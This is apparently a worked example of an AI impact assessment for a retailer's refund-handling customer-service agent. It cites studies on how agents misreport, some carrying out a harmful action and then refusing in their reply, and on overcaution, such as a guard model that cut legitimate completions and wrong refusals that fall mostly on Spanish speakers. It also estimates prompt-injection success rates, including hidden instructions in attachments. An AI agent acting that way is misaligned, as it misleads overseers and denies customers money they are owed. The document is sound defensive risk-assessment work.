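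Fifteen successes in 300 tests are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 8%, or roughly 1.5 to 4 successful attacks a year. Published tests suggest the rate could be much higher for some agents. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) tried 100 scripted manipulations on five models. The manipulations worked about 13% to 17% of the time in a group of services that included a shopping hotline. The models had no tools and gave only one reply, so the test measured how often their replies went along with breaking the rules, not how often a refund was completed.

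*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that did have tools. In customer service, attacks planted in outside material succeeded 23.4% of the time against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and 75.1% against Google's agent framework with Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked on another agent, which raises these rates, and newer models may do better. Still, at 23.4% the retailer would face about 11 successful attacks a year.

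Restricting the agent to one record protects customers even if the estimated 5% attack success rate is badly wrong, because it reduces the worst case from 900,000 people to one per attack. Reducing the success rate from 5% to 1% only divides the risk by five. But the retailer needs both changes to meet its limits, because restricting access alone would still expose 2.4 customers a year, above the limit of one.

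The retailer therefore restricts the agent to sending replies only to the address on the account, and uses ordinary software to remove hidden text from attachments. A tester then tries 300 new attacks, and none succeeds. The tester checks payments and sent emails instead of relying on the agent's answers, because Chen and colleagues found that some agents frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused it in their reply.

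No attack succeeded in the test, so by the 3/*n* rule the true success rate is probably no higher than about 1%, or an average of at most 0.48 successful attacks a year. At a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in a year would be 38%. This estimate covers only attacks like those in the test. The victim might be someone whose email account an attacker has taken over, since the attacker could then receive the code and the agent's replies.

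### Harm from wrong refund decisions

At an error rate of 0.5%, the agent gets 30 of its 6,000 refund decisions wrong each month. It pays 10 customers who are not owed a refund and refuses 20 who are. With an average claim of $60, the retailer overpays $600 and keeps $1,200 it owes customers, for a net gain of $600.

Over a year, the agent would wrongly refuse refunds to 240 people. Some will have returned a faulty product, such as a kettle, and be left without the product or the money. The loss could be anything from a nuisance to a week's food budget. They may also have to spend an evening arguing with their bank, or read a reply implying that they lied.

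A refusal can also affect a customer's later claims. In Baek and colleagues' refund task, an internal risk flag on the customer's account changes the procedure. If the retailer counted rejected claims towards such a flag, one wrong refusal could make another more likely. The retailer therefore decides not to count claims that the agent has rejected.

Complaints reveal only part of the problem. If one in four wrongly refused customers complains, managers will hear from five of the 20. The other 15 may have given up or may not know they were entitled to the money.

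Staff do worse than the agent overall, with 48 wrong decisions a month, 24 of them refusals. But people who write in Spanish make 10% of the requests and receive eight of the agent's 20 wrong refusals. If staff errors fall evenly across languages, staff wrongly refuse only 2.4 Spanish speakers a month. The agent would then reduce total errors but make Spanish speakers more than three times as likely to be refused money they are owed.

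B.9.3 recommends considering whether automated decisions are appropriate at all. The retailer decides that the agent can approve refunds but not refuse them. The agent must send each of the 900 refusals it would make in a month to a person, with the customer's message and the order attached. Reviewers who read Spanish handle the messages written in Spanish. At four minutes each, the reviews take 60 hours a month.

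If reviewers catch 80% of the wrong refusals, an average of four customers a month will still be wrongly refused, including 1.6 who write in Spanish. Both figures are below those for staff. But if reviewers catch less than 70%, wrong refusals of Spanish speakers will exceed the limit. About 98% of the proposed refusals are correct, so reviewers could easily get into the habit of approving them.

The agent could also in effect refuse a customer without proposing a refusal, for instance by apologizing for a broken lamp and closing the ticket. So each week staff read 200 closed tickets that mention a return or refund but ended without a payment.

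Making the agent more cautious would be a poor way to reduce fraud. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested a second model that checked each action against the shop's policy. With this guard, Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 25.3% of attacks instead of 28.2%, but its score for refusing attacks while still completing related legitimate requests fell from 66.4% to 63.7%. For the retailer, the extra caution would mean refusing more legitimate requests from honest customers.

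### Effects on society

In the record, the retailer rates the effects on society as small and gives its reasons. The agent serves one retailer of household goods, and a refused refund does not cut anyone off from housing, credit or medical care. The call centre is in a large city, where ten posts are a small share of the jobs. The retailer has asked the vendor how much energy the agent uses and enters "unknown" until the vendor answers.

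The effects could be larger if many retailers bought the same agent. Spanish speakers would then encounter the same fault at each of them, and total job losses would be higher. One retailer cannot prevent this, but it can report the language problem to the supplier. B.10.3 recommends requiring a supplier to take corrective action when its system has effects that conflict with the buyer's approach to responsible AI.

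### The decision and who approves it

The retailer has three options. Deploying the agent as supplied would break all three limits. Rejecting the agent would avoid the attacks and the job losses, but customers would keep waiting for replies, and staff would go on wrongly refusing 24 people a month. The retailer chooses to deploy the agent with restrictions.

MANAGE 2.1 in the NIST framework also calls for a comparison with alternatives that do not use AI. A web form could pay refunds for parcels that the courier has marked as lost, and hidden instructions could not affect it. The form is worth having whether or not the retailer buys the agent, but it could not answer most of the 40,000 messages.

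The head of customer service benefits from the savings, so the retailer designates its chief risk officer to give the approval that Clause 6.1.3 requires. The officer receives the whole impact assessment and accepts these remaining risks:

- Attacks expose up to 0.48 customers a year, if future attacks resemble those in the retest.
- Four customers a month lose a refund they are owed.
- The retailer overpays about $600 a month.
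- Four employees lose their jobs.

The officer's signature does not mean customers or employees have agreed to any of this. The retailer therefore tells customers that an AI system is answering, and gives each person it refuses a reason and a way to reach a different member of staff. Control A.8.3 requires a way for people to report adverse impacts. MEASURE 3.3 also includes a way to appeal the outcome.

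### Release conditions and reassessment

The retailer will release the agent only when all of these conditions hold:

- The payment system blocks a $201 refund, and a second payment that would take an order over $200.
- A tester signed in as the agent fails to open any of 50 other customers' records.
- The 300 new attacks produce no success on the exact version going live.
- Reviewers catch at least 16 of 20 wrong refusals planted among ordinary ones.
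- The vendor agrees in writing to give notice before changing the model.

Sixteen out of 20 is weak evidence, because reviewers who catch only 65% on average could get that result by luck. The retailer will plant ten more each month and look at the running total.

The agent starts with 10% of messages for four weeks. That would include about 600 refund decisions, with three expected errors at the 0.5% rate, which is too few to confirm that rate. The four weeks should be enough to reveal a broken connection or replies that customers cannot understand.

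CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's summary of the guidance, recommends assessment at design, at deployment and whenever significant changes occur. For a buyer, the nearest thing to the design stage is the period before it signs the contract, when it can still insist on access to one record at a time. After launch, the retailer will reassess every six months and in these cases:

- Someone proposes a different model, a higher refund limit, another language or a new data source.
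- The agent sends one customer's data to another.
- Reviewers catch less than 70% of planted errors over three months.
- Staff identify ten or more hostile messages in a month.

The last threshold tests the assumption about attacks. At 48 hostile messages a year, the retailer should see four a month on average, and would see ten or more in a single month by chance only about once in ten years.

### The completed record

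The NIST entries follow the crosswalk described earlier where it fits, and otherwise the wording of the subcategory.

| Line | Entry | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Answer messages; refund up to $200 an order | 6.1.4, A.9.4 | MAP 1.1, 3.3 |
| Foreseeable misuse | False claims, staff snooping, vouchers instead of cash, hidden instructions | 6.1.4, B.5.3 | MAP 1.1, in part |
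| Environment | Own account; the payment system enforces the limit | A.4.2, A.4.5 | MAP 4.2 |
| Reachable data | 900,000 records, cut to one per ticket | A.4.3, B.5.4 | MEASURE 2.10 |
| Affected groups | Customers, gift recipients, 24 staff | 6.1.4, A.5.4 | MAP 1.1 |
| Benefits | Faster replies; 1,410 hours saved a month | B.5.3 | MAP 3.1 |
| Harm from attacks | 2.4 a year exposing up to 900,000 each, cut to at most 0.48 exposing one | 6.1.2, 6.1.4 | MAP 5.1, MEASURE 2.7 |
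| Harm from refusals | 20 a month, cut to 4; Spanish speakers 8, cut to 1.6 | 6.1.2, A.5.4 | MAP 3.2, MEASURE 2.11 |
| Harm to staff | Ten posts, four dismissals | B.5.3, B.5.4 | MAP 3.2 |
| Effects on society | Small; energy use unknown | A.5.5 | MAP 1.1 |
| Human review | A person decides every proposed refusal | A.9.3 | MAP 3.5 |
| Appeals | Reason given; a different employee decides | A.8.3 | MEASURE 3.3 |
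| Residual risk | Accepted by the chief risk officer | 6.1.3 | MANAGE 1.4 |
| Decision | Deploy with limits, once the five conditions hold | A.6.2.4, A.6.2.5 | MANAGE 1.1 |
| Reassessment | Every six months, or in the listed cases | 8.2, 8.4 | MEASURE 3.1 |

### If hostile messages are ten times as common

The retailer has the least evidence for the share of hostile messages, because its logs contain only the attacks that someone recognized. Suppose the true share is one in 1,000, with everything else unchanged. The agent would then face 480 attempts a year and, at a success rate of up to 1%, up to 4.8 would succeed. That could exceed the limit of one exposed customer a year, so the decision would change from deploying with limits to refusing deployment, at least for now.

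More testing could change it back. At 480 attempts, the success rate has to be below about 0.21%, and showing that would take 1,440 tests with no successful attempt, instead of 300. Alternatively, the agent could draft replies for staff to check and send. That would be a different use with its own assessment, and it would save much less time.

A lower share of hostile messages would not make the original design acceptable. If a successful attack exposed all 900,000 records within reach, a 5% success rate would expose an average of 45,000 people per attempt. To keep the average within one exposed customer a year, the retailer could receive no more than one hostile message every 45,000 years.
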